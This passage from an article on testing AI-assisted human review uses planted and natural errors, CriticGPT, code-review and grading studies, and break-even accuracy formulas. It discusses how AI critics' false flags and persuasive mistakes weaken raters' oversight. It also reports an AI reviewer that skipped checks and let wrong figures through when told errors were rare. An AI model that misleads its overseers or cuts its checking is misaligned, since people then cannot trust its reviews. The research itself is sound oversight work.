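When contractors compared critiques of the same code, they preferred the critique by a person working with CriticGPT to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time. They preferred the critique by CriticGPT alone to the unaided person's 62.8% of the time.

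The contractors therefore removed some of CriticGPT's false bug reports but not all. As in the invented test, assistance led people to report more real problems and more imaginary ones. The study's two main test sets contain only code with known bugs, so they can't show which effect would be larger in a normal mix of good and bad code.

### Planted and natural bugs in the same study

McAleese and colleagues also compared their planted bugs with the natural ones. The planted bugs were more severe, and unaided contractors were less likely to write a comprehensive critique of code that contained them. But the natural set includes only bugs that a person had already caught, so it makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are.

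The basic version of CriticGPT, which lacked a search step that produced longer critiques, did better on planted bugs than its results on natural ones would suggest. Training on planted bugs had taught it to leave out types of error that contractors seldom planted. A critic's catch rate on planted bugs can therefore rise while the critic becomes less likely to mention other kinds of mistake, so a developer who trains on planted errors needs a separate test with natural ones.

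### The "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers without planted errors. A contractor had rated each answer "flawless", and most did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

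These figures do not show that critiques help people find four times as many errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a check that did not select answers this way. If CriticGPT flagged 25 of every 100 "flawless" answers, contractors would agree with it on 6 of those 25. That is 6% of the full set, the same share that a second unaided reading found. If it flagged 50, the share would be 12%.

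The flagged answers may also have already been worse, in which case unaided contractors would have found more problems in them too. Since these answers had no known errors, some of the 24% may be false flags that contractors accepted. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning the flagged answers to contractors with or without the critique, then having experts check the alleged problems.

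The result still shows that an AI critic can pick out answers worth rechecking, but not how much the critique improved the second contractor's judgement.

### What CriticGPT did not measure

McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more problems leads to better labels, but acknowledged that critics might introduce new, consistent biases. They did not report final label accuracy separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy raters gained in the first case or lost in the second.

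An appendix to the paper describes a direct test of accuracy. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code. In the assisted version, they also saw a critique of each solution. The critiques did not help significantly.

False flags matter in this test because a convincing complaint about the correct solution can make a rater choose the wrong one. That may be part of the reason for the disappointing result, but McAleese and colleagues suggest another. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to problems this hard, whereas each critique came from a single attempt by an early critic, which couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions. Splitting the contractors' answers by whether the critiques were right would help distinguish between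 these explanations.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the automated code reviewer that OpenAI developed after CriticGPT. The reviewer can inspect a whole repository and run programs, and its designers accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which suggests that many of the comments are useful, although programmers can also act on mistaken ones.

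Like CriticGPT's natural set, the new reviewer's test on known bugs contains only problems that people had already identified, so it can't show whether the reviewer is right when it reports something new. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the four-cell test, that mistake would appear as lower accuracy with assistance on flawed items that the assistant misses, but they don't report the comparison of people with and without the tool needed to measure it.

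### Code review with injected bugs

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared people reviewing code with and without an automated review. They planted 48 issues, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation, in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and some from a review that the researchers had written to include every planted issue but presented as automatic. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind.

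| | Manual | With ChatGPT's review | With complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review provided | none provided | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues reported, planted or not (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time spent (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

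Developers given ChatGPT's code review found no more of the planted issues than developers without it, although the review had identified 42% of those issues. Tufano and colleagues think the review drew developers' attention to the lines it mentioned and away from the rest of the code.

A rough calculation shows how large the two effects could be. Suppose developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct flags. Of every 100 planted issues, 42 would come from ChatGPT and only 8 from the developers' own search, even though ChatGPT had left 58 for them to find. That is about one in seven. If developers working alone would have found half of both groups, help raised the catch rate by 50 points on the issues ChatGPT flagged and lowered it by 36 points on those it missed. The two effects cancel out almost exactly. (This calculation mixes means with medians, and the issues ChatGPT missed were probably harder,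 so the true effects may have been smaller.)

The experiment was also small. In its regression analysis, ChatGPT's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to double. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still cites the experiment as a warning against over-trust, which is reasonable if the finding of no difference isn't treated as precise. Current models would also catch far more than 42% of the planted issues, leaving fewer for people to miss.

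Every program contained at least one planted issue, so the experiment had no clean items. ChatGPT reported no issues in a stopwatch program with four planted issues, but 14 in a maze generator with only one. Two outside developers judged ChatGPT's additional issues less severe, on average, than the planted ones. Developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews, but the researchers hadn't included any advice they knew to be false, so it isn't clear how good the developers were at rejecting bad suggestions. A follow-up could add a few invented issues to the complete review and count how many of them developers keep.

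### Wrong labels filled in beforehand

Annotation projects often fill in an AI's label and ask a person to confirm or correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop*. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the figure given with each table was correct. The researchers had chosen these figures but presented them as an AI's. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

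How often workers caught a wrong figure depended heavily on the kind of mistake.

| Planted mistake | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as swapped digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the task's definitions | 31% |

A single catch rate therefore depends on which errors the researcher plants. These workers would catch about 77% of planted errors if nine in ten were digit errors, but only about 36% if nine in ten were definition errors. Digit errors are easy to plant, so a hurried researcher may well choose them and greatly overestimate how many mistakes the workers would catch from an AI that misunderstands definitions.

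Workers can also reject correct figures. In one table, only 21% accepted the supposed AI's figure, which was correct. To see why it was correct, they needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Beck and colleagues also asked half of the workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This extra work made them less likely to reject both wrong and correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but a regression that adjusted for workers' characteristics found no significant difference. If the researchers had planted only wrong figures, the requirement would have appeared to reduce accuracy.

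Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the top 10% made no meaningful difference. Because everyone saw an AI figure, the experiment can compare interfaces and workers, but it can't show whether workers would have been more accurate without the figures.

Studies that record only whether answers are right or wrong can miss the reason for an error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This excludes unrelated mistakes, but some doctors might have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

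### Wrong grades with an AI or human label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, June 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece treated a mistake differently if they thought an AI had made it. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10 and gave it a new score. The suggestion was always wrong, because the work deserved an 8 half the time and a 2 the other half. The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

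The study measured how far each teacher's new score was from the fair score. A teacher who left the suggested score unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| Suggested score | Distance with "colleague" label | Distance with "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For the harsh score, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Their headline figure of 22% comes from this estimate. The difference between the raw averages is only 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient score, the label made no significant difference.

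A list next to the work marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily find the fair score. Many still gave a final score far from it. The checklist was deliberately easy so that the teachers would hardly need to judge the work itself, and differences between the groups would reflect how willing they were to overrule each source.

The experiment therefore isolates how the label affects teachers' corrections of a wrong score. It doesn't measure the net effect. No group graded without a suggested score, so the distance in the table can't count as a loss. Nobody saw a correct suggestion either, and if an AI label makes teachers more willing to accept harsh scores, it may also make them more willing to accept harsh scores that are fair, which would improve their grading. Measuring the net effect would require a group with no suggestion, groups with fair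 suggestions under each label, and an estimate of how often a real AI grader is wrong.

The AI label had its clearest effect on younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the intervals for some of the groups overlap. The researchers explain the result using teachers' ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility, but teachers gave these ratings after choosing a score, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that score.

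### How often to plant errors

If planted errors are too common, raters may become more suspicious than they would be in their normal work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that an unusually high share of cancers in a list of scans may subconsciously change how readily radiologists report an abnormality. In the four-cell test, greater suspicion would raise accuracy on flawed items and lower it on clean ones.

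*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues built radiologists' trust in advice before planting errors in it. The 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between each pair of figures combines the gain from correct suggestions, the loss from wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

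In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers saw three wrong figures at the start and the other half saw three correct ones, but the two groups performed almost the same on the later tables. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that an assistant's record matters much more when people learn the correct answers. The error rate may still matter, because even workers who started with three correct figures saw errors in four of ten tables, so none of them experienced an AI that was nearly always right.

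A real labelling project can test its raters with only a few planted errors. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 10% of 5,000 items, and the researcher replaces its advice with a planted error on a random 2%. Raters now see wrong advice about 12% of the time, a change that few would notice. The 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 points. Estimating how much the wrong advice lowers accuracy also requires unaided ratings of the same items, and the margin grows to about 14 points. The project must then discard or relabel these items so that the test doesn't add errors to the data.

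### When raters suspect a test

Raters who realise that some mistakes were planted may look for signs of tampering instead of doing the job normally. A bug written in a different coding style from the rest of the program, or advice that is much shorter than usual, can reveal the test.

McAleese and colleagues checked for such signs by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the contractors' edits left no obvious traces. Larger models did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs rather than signs of editing. Another precaution is to have the same people make harmless edits to the clean items, so that signs of editing don't reveal which items are flawed.

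Researchers can also ask raters afterwards whether they suspected a test, and compare catch rates early and late in the study. If the catch rate rises, false alarms on the clean items help to explain why. If false alarms rise too, raters have probably become more suspicious. If false alarms stay the same or fall, raters are getting better at the task or have learned to recognise planted errors. Checking a few natural errors from the same period can show which, because skill at the task should help with those too.

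### Comparing planted with natural errors

The best check on a test with planted errors is to give the same raters a mix of planted and natural errors. Experts need to find the natural errors by thoroughly examining a random sample of items. Otherwise the test will include only natural errors that someone has already noticed, as in both of OpenAI's sets of known bugs.

Researchers should first compare how often unaided raters catch planted errors and natural ones. The rates may differ because the two sets contain different mixes of error types, so it helps to sort both sets by type, as Beck and colleagues did, and compare the rates within each type. If planted and natural errors of the same type are about equally hard to catch, researchers can reweight the planted results to match the natural mix.

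Assistance may affect planted and natural errors differently even if unaided raters catch both equally often. Suppose unaided raters catch 60% of each kind, while assisted raters catch 55% of the planted errors and 45% of the natural ones. A test with planted errors would show a loss of 5 percentage points when the real loss is 15. This could happen if the assistant gives detailed, plausible reasons for its own mistakes but the planted advice contains only a wrong verdict. Asking the assistant to write reasons for the planted verdicts too would make the two kinds of error more alike, but only a comparison with natural errors can show whether both affect raters in the same way.

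## Calculating how accurate the assistant must be

If the gain and the loss stay the same, the net effect rises in a straight line as the assistant gets more accurate:

net effect = pG − (1 − p)L = p(G + L) − L

The net effect is zero when p(G + L) equals L, so the break-even accuracy is:

p* = L / (G + L)

Only the ratio of loss to gain matters. If the two are equal, the assistant must be right more than 50% of the time. If the loss is twice the gain, it must be right more than 67% of the time. The invented study of 500 items has a gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.15, so p* = 0.15/0.25 = 60%. The distance from break-even also gives the size of the effect:

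net effect = (p − p*)(G + L)

That study's assistant was 88% accurate, 28 points above break-even, and 0.28 × 0.25 gives the 7-point improvement found before.

### When the loss is zero or negative

The formula applies when the assistant's help makes human labels more accurate on items the assistant gets right and less accurate on items it gets wrong. In other cases, the threshold is unnecessary or means something different.

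| Gain | Loss | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Help pays above p* |
| Positive | Zero or negative | Help pays at any accuracy above zero |
| Zero or negative | Positive | Help hurts at any accuracy below 100% |
| Negative | Negative | Help pays only below p* |

(The last row would describe raters who react against whatever the assistant recommends.)

The signs need checking first, because the formula returns a number even when there is no threshold. Xu and colleagues measured a gain of 17.4 points and a loss of −5.3, meaning that raters improved on both slices, and the formula gives −44%. A gain of 5 and a loss of −8 would give 267%, which looks like an impossible standard even though the assistance would help at any accuracy.

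There may be a real loss even when the measured loss is near zero, so it is safer to repeat the calculation with the largest loss consistent with the data. For Xu and colleagues, that is about 3 points, which gives a break-even accuracy of 3/20.4, or 15%. Their model was above this, with 46 of the 122 items right (38%). For the evidence-only help that Jain and colleagues tested, a loss of 6 points and the measured gain of 8 give a break-even accuracy of 43%. Their assistant was also above break-even, at 60.5%.

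### Two forms of help on the same tasks

The two forms of help that Shi and colleagues tested have quite different thresholds, although the two models were about equally accurate.

| | List of answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Loss | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 68.8% | 55.6% |
| Model's accuracy | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Net effect | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |

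Sonnet was a few points short of what its form of help required, and Gemini was comfortably above.

These results use majority votes of three raters. For individual raters, with all eight datasets weighted equally, the break-even accuracy is 54% for the list and 38% for subtasks. If the gain and the loss are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 46% to 62% for the list and 31% to 45% for subtasks. Sonnet's list passes on this scoring, having raised average individual accuracy on the held-out items from 54.6% to 57.3%. A project that takes one rating per item and one that takes votes of three could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant, so the break-even calculation should use whichever kind of label the project will keep.

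Help that passes break-even beats unaided raters, but the assistant alone may do better still. Let a₁ and a₀ stand for assisted accuracy on the assistant-right and assistant-wrong items. Assisted raters beat the assistant only if they correct more of its mistakes than they spoil of its correct answers:

p/(1 − p) < a₀/(1 − a₁)

In the invented study, the right-hand side is 0.45/0.15 = 3, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%. Assisted raters would therefore beat both unaided raters and the assistant only if the assistant's accuracy were between 60% and 75%. For the subtasks, the range is 56% to 67%. Gemini's accuracy is in that range, and groups of raters using its subtasks scored 64.5%, about one percentage point higher than Gemini alone. For the list of answers, the upper limit is about 56%, below the break-even accuracy of 69%, so raters with the list could not have beaten both unaided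 raters and the assistant at any level of assistant accuracy.

### How advice can make a person worse than either alone

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked through an example in which a 70% accurate aid and a 60% accurate user are right only 55% of the time together. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, regardless of whether it is right. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time:

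0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

Both assumptions are needed. If rejecting advice took no time, the user would still be right on 60% of the remaining problems, and the combined accuracy would be 65%. Under the half-and-half rule, advice makes the user less accurate only if their accuracy after rejecting it falls below 50%.

Help becomes worthwhile if the user can tell good advice from bad. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, even though rejecting advice reduces accuracy as much as before. About 2 of the 11 extra percentage points come from accepting more advice overall, and the rest come from accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. The user and the aid together are still less accurate than the aid alone, which is right 70% of the time.

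The same examples can be expressed as gains and losses, assuming the user's unaided accuracy is 60% whether the aid is right or wrong.

| Advice accepted | Aid's accuracy | Combined accuracy | Gain | Loss | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all advice | 70% | 55% | 10 points | 40 points | 80% |
| 70% of right, 30% of wrong | 70% | 66% | 22 points | 32 points | 59% |
| 90% of right, 10% of wrong | 55% | 68% | 34 points | 24 points | 41% |

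A discerning user does better with a 55% accurate aid than a less discerning user does with a 70% accurate aid. Lehner and colleagues doubted that users would be discerning without special measures, because users would have to judge an aid more accurate than themselves before working on the problem. That argument is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find, for example when the aid cites a page that the user can open.

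### Break-even from switching rates

Berger and colleagues give a formula for accuracy with advice that uses the rates at which people switch answers. Let h be a person's unaided accuracy, r the rate of adopting right advice that contradicts a wrong answer, and f the rate of adopting wrong advice that contradicts a right answer. Then:

assisted accuracy = hp + h(1 − p)(1 − f) + (1 − h)pr

The three terms cover cases where both are right, cases where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and cases where the person is wrong and takes right advice. The formula assumes that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Subtracting h leaves the net effect:

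(1 − h)pr − h(1 − p)f

So the gain is (1 − h)r and the loss is hf. The net effect is zero when the odds of the assistant being right are:

p/(1 − p) = hf / ((1 − h)r)

Across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, when correct advice contradicted people's answers, they adopted it 34% of the time, so r = 34%. When their own answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time, so f = 20%. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the break-even odds are 0.14/0.102 = 1.37, or an accuracy of about 58%, and this threshold rises steeply with the person's skill.

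| Unaided accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 84% |

People who can't tell right advice from wrong adopt both at the same rate, so r and f cancel out and p* equals h. The assistant then has to be more accurate than the person it advises. Any ability to tell right advice from wrong lowers p* below h.

For the fullest output that Jain and colleagues tested, the practised raters' 7-point improvement alone would raise the threshold from about 54% to 63%, which is above the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%.

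Using one value of h for all items is a simplification, since people usually do worse on the items an AI gets wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in 77% of cases. It was right and contradicted the person in 21% of all cases, and wrong and contradicted the person in 13%. Unaided people were therefore right about 73% of the time when the AI was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. With those two values of h, the break-even accuracy is 55%.

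Their direct comparison of people with and without advice implies a gain of about 5.5 points and a loss of about 5.3, which puts the threshold at 49%. The switching rates imply effects nearly twice as large, 9 and 11 points. One likely reason is that multiplying averages from ten very different datasets doesn't give the average effect. Switching rates are good enough for a rough threshold, but a project that has measured the gain and the loss directly should use those measurements.

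A lower break-even accuracy doesn't always mean the assistant helps more. Suppose the 70% accurate raters become more willing to switch, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad, so that r rises from 34% to 60% and f from 20% to 43%. The break-even accuracy rises from 58% to 63%, but if the assistant is 77% accurate, the net effect also rises, from 4.6 points to 6.9. Berger and colleagues similarly conclude that people took too little advice from AI that was usually better than they were.

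### Letting a second person break ties

Berger and colleagues' alternative is to hide the AI's answer and bring in a second person only when the first disagrees with it. With two possible labels, this amounts to a majority vote, so if everyone's mistakes are independent:

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)p

Tie-breaking changes accuracy by h(1 − h)(2p − 1) compared with one unaided person, so the assistant's break-even accuracy is 50% however skilled the people are. If h is 70% and p is 77%, tie-breaking adds 11 percentage points and advice adds less than 5.

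Real mistakes overlap, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Berger and colleagues calculated the benefit from more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. Using the unaided judgements, they formed every possible pair of people for each case and worked out what the procedure would have decided. The procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points overall.

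In four of these datasets, some people also saw explanations of the AI's advice, across 16 conditions. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's decision was little better than chance.

Tie-breaking is more accurate than advice only when the AI is right. When a correct AI and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people adopted the AI's answer when they received it as advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person overruled the AI only 47% of the time, whereas people given advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. Tie-breaking was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9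 points less accurate when it was wrong. Tie-breaking therefore gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, but it is a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants people to catch the AI's mistakes.

Tie-breaking also needs a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would give the advice arm the same amount of labour, for instance by asking a second assisted rater whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Tie-breaking helped people of every skill level on average, but it did slightly worse than advice when the second person was among the least accurate third. The advice came from a language model in only one of the ten datasets, and that model was an old version of ChatGPT. People might adopt more advice, both right and wrong, from a current model that argues well.

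### When some errors cost more than others

In the invented test of 400 programs, the assistant's help led raters to catch 15 more bugs and wrongly reject 25 more clean programs. Although accuracy fell, the help is still worthwhile if a missed bug is more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times as bad as a false alarm.

With unequal costs, the assistant's overall accuracy no longer settles the matter, because it could improve by making fewer false flags while still missing expensive bugs. It helps to calculate a separate threshold for each type of item:

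- **Programs with a bug:** a correct flag raises raters' accuracy by 30 points and a miss lowers it by 20. The assistant must flag more than 20/50 = 40% of bugs, and it flags 70%.
- **Clean programs:** a correct pass raises raters' accuracy by 5 points and a false flag lowers it by 35. The assistant must pass more than 35/40 = 87.5% of clean programs, and it passes 67%.

The assistant is already good enough at finding bugs. Its developers should work on the false flags.

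*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* gives a real example of a benefit that accuracy doesn't show. Reviewers checked whether a creditor was requesting more than the original complaint allowed. The assistant raised their accuracy on this requirement only from 90% to 91%. But assisted reviewers caught 17 of the 18 faulty requests, while unaided reviewers caught 11. Assisted reviewers also wrongly rejected about five more of the 186 valid requests than unaided reviewers did. If missing an inflated claim is worse than giving a valid one a second look, the assistant was clearly useful.

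In the robot tasks in Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, raters who had the list of answers approved 8.5 more of every 100 detailed unsafe plans. If approving an unsafe plan is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, accuracy on an equal number of safe plans would have to rise by 85 percentage points to compensate. Unaided raters were already about 85% accurate across the robot tasks, so a rise that large is impossible.

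### Putting a price on time

Help that saves time may be worthwhile even if it adds some errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, defines a "break-even defect cost" for this trade-off:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per label / extra errors per label

If assistance saves 2 minutes per label and adds 3 errors per 100 labels, it saves 2/0.03, or about 67 minutes, for each added error. Assistance is worth using if dealing with an error later takes less time than that. This would be true if an expert could find and fix a wrong label in 15 minutes, but probably not if the label sent a team looking for a safety problem that doesn't exist.

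The estimate is very sensitive to the number of extra errors. If a study's interval runs from zero to 6 extra errors per 100, the break-even point could be anywhere from 33 minutes to infinity.

The rule reverses for help that is slower but more accurate. If assistance adds 2 minutes per label in the invented study and raises accuracy by 7 points, it is worth using only if avoiding an error is worth more than 2/0.07, or about 29 minutes, of labeling time. This case is common, since every form of help that Jain and colleagues tested made raters slower. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang point out in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the person, and that experts can spend a lot of time resolving the disagreement.

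Time can also go straight into the break-even accuracy. If help saves t minutes per label and an error costs c minutes:

p* = (L − t/c) / (G + L)

If each error wastes an hour, the accuracy threshold in the invented study falls from 60% to 47% when the assistant saves 2 minutes, and rises to 73% when it adds 2 minutes.

A time saving is not always good, because the quickest way to save time is to stop checking. Lijo models a reviewer who needs 5 minutes on average to find an error and believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of what it is. When errors are common enough to be worth checking for, this reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task but, once the extra errors are counted, ends up 33.5 minutes worse off than a reviewer who knows the true rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model let no wrong figures through when the instructions gave the true error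 rate, but when they understated it tenfold, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each document and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents. The experiment doesn't show how strongly people would react.

Speed and accuracy don't need to be weighed against each other when assistance improves both, as it did in the default judgment study. Researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without the assistant. Assisted students were 5.3 points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

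The break-even rule helps explain this success. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so it would have helped even students who couldn't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Each recommendation also linked to a quotation or table in the case files. Students saved the most time where they would otherwise have had to search many pages, so checking the assistant's answer was probably much quicker than finding the answer themselves.

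The study has some limits. The students were new to the work and had up to 10 minutes per case, while court staff spend about four. Defects were also rare, so the data provide little evidence of how students respond when the assistant overlooks one.

### Why the gain and the loss change

All these thresholds assume that raters respond in the same way to a more accurate assistant. The most direct way to test this is to vary the assistant's accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance, which suggests a break-even point between 60% and 85% for that task. This estimate doesn't assume a constant gain and loss, because the study measured people's performance with each aid.

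Shi and colleagues' results can be used to test whether the gain and loss from the list of answers are the same on every task. If they were, Sonnet's accuracy on each task would predict how much the list helps. The table compares those predictions with the actual changes on held-out items.

| Task | Sonnet's accuracy | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 46.6% | −5.2 | −4.9 |
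| Reasoning puzzles | 49.2% | −4.6 | +1.7 |
| Preferred replies | 53.4% | −3.6 | +4.1 |
| Suspicious AI agents | 68.9% | 0.0 | about +5 |
| Cultural questions | 72.8% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Household robots | 78.3% | +2.2 | −2.1 |
| Web-search questions | 81.2% | +2.9 | −27.1 |
| Treating groups differently | 84.5% | +3.7 | +31.1 |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

The pooled threshold predicts the direction correctly on three tasks and incorrectly on four. Some of the small misses may be due to chance, but the two largest are not. On the web-search questions, raters saw much worse advice than the 81.2% suggests, because their assistant could not search. On the questions about treating groups differently, unaided raters were right only 38% of the time, so they had few correct answers that bad advice could change. With Berger and colleagues' switching rates, the break-even accuracy for such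 raters is about 27%, not 69%.

The same form of help can also have different effects on different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on law-school admission questions, explanations written by a language model helped people most, both to agree with correct predictions and to recover from wrong ones. On visual puzzles, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate.

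A new model changes the mix of mistakes as well as their number. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20 of 100 items. On 10 of them, raters usually see through the mistake and the loss is 9 points. On the other 10, the mistake is persuasive and the loss is 30 points. The average loss is 19.5 points, and with a gain of 10 points the break-even accuracy is 66%. An update then fixes half of the mistakes:

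| Mistakes fixed | New accuracy | New loss | New break-even accuracy | New net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The obvious ones | 90% | 30 points | 75% | +6.0 points |
| The persuasive ones | 90% | 9 points | 47% | +8.1 points |

Both updates improve on the old net effect of 4.1 points, but the two models have very different thresholds even though they are equally accurate. The threshold could also fall if the remaining mistakes are on items that raters get wrong even without help, because those mistakes would turn few correct answers into wrong ones.

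If people ignore a model's uncertain answers, it also matters which of its answers improve. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assumed that a person accepts an AI's answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the problem alone, which takes effort. More accurate answers below that confidence level then don't help the team. On one artificial dataset, training a simple model for the team's payoff cut its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the expected payoff from 0.52 to about 0.6. The evidence from real data is weaker. In predicting hospital deaths, the same method raised the expected payoff but lowered the payoff calculated from actual outcomes. These experiments also used simulated people.

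Greater trust can also increase the loss. Jones and colleagues' participants followed bad advice more often when it came from an assistant with a perfect record. But trust alone can't make raters less accurate overall if the assistant is more accurate than they are and they adopt right advice at least as readily as wrong advice. Raters who copy everything score as well as the assistant. A developer who relies on raters for oversight still needs to track the loss, even when the assistant's accuracy is far above break-even.

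### When to measure again

A break-even figure can reasonably carry over to a new version of the same assistant if the tasks, the raters and the form of help stay the same, and the new version's accuracy is well above the threshold. That accuracy has to be measured on the advice that raters will see. The break-even figure needs to be measured again if the interface or type of task changes, if raters become much more skilled, or if the assistant switches to a different model family, which may make quite different mistakes.

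If raters have already labelled a set of items without help, part of the new measurement requires no new ratings. A researcher can run the new model on the same items and calculate the raters' unaided accuracy separately for the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong. Combining these values with the old switching rates gives a forecast.

Suppose a new model is right on 93% of the items in the invented study, and unaided raters were right on 76% of those and 36% of the rest. With the old switching rates of 40% and 25%, the forecast is:

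gain: 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.096

loss: 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09

break-even accuracy: 0.09/0.186 = 48%

net effect: 0.93 × 0.096 − 0.07 × 0.09 = 0.083

The switching rates are the weak part of this forecast, because the new model may be more persuasive. In the worst case, raters would lose every correct answer they would have given unaided on the items the assistant gets wrong. For the new model, that loss would be 0.36, which gives a break-even accuracy of 0.36/0.456, or 79%. At 93% accuracy, the new model would improve average accuracy even if raters caught none of its mistakes, as long as the gain doesn't shrink.

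The project can check the gain with a small assisted trial on items the assistant gets right, which are plentiful. If the new model's accuracy falls between the forecast threshold and the worst-case threshold, the project also needs new assisted ratings on the items the model gets wrong. If the raters' job is to catch mistakes, the project needs those ratings regardless of the model's accuracy.

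## Choosing which items and raters should get assistance

A break-even accuracy calculated for a whole batch doesn't account for differences between items. Many assistants give a confidence score with each label, and if those scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the labels given with 70% confidence are correct. A project can then use confidence routing, which means deciding item by item whether to use an unaided rater, an assisted rater or the AI's own label.

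In the invented study of 500 items, assisted raters were more accurate than unaided raters when the assistant was more than 60% accurate, and the assistant alone was more accurate than assisted raters when its accuracy was above 75%. The table gives the expected accuracy for three true-or-false statements, assuming that raters' accuracy on items the assistant gets right, and on items it gets wrong, is the same at every level of confidence.

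| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Unaided rater | Assisted rater | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 67.5% | 65% | Unaided rater |
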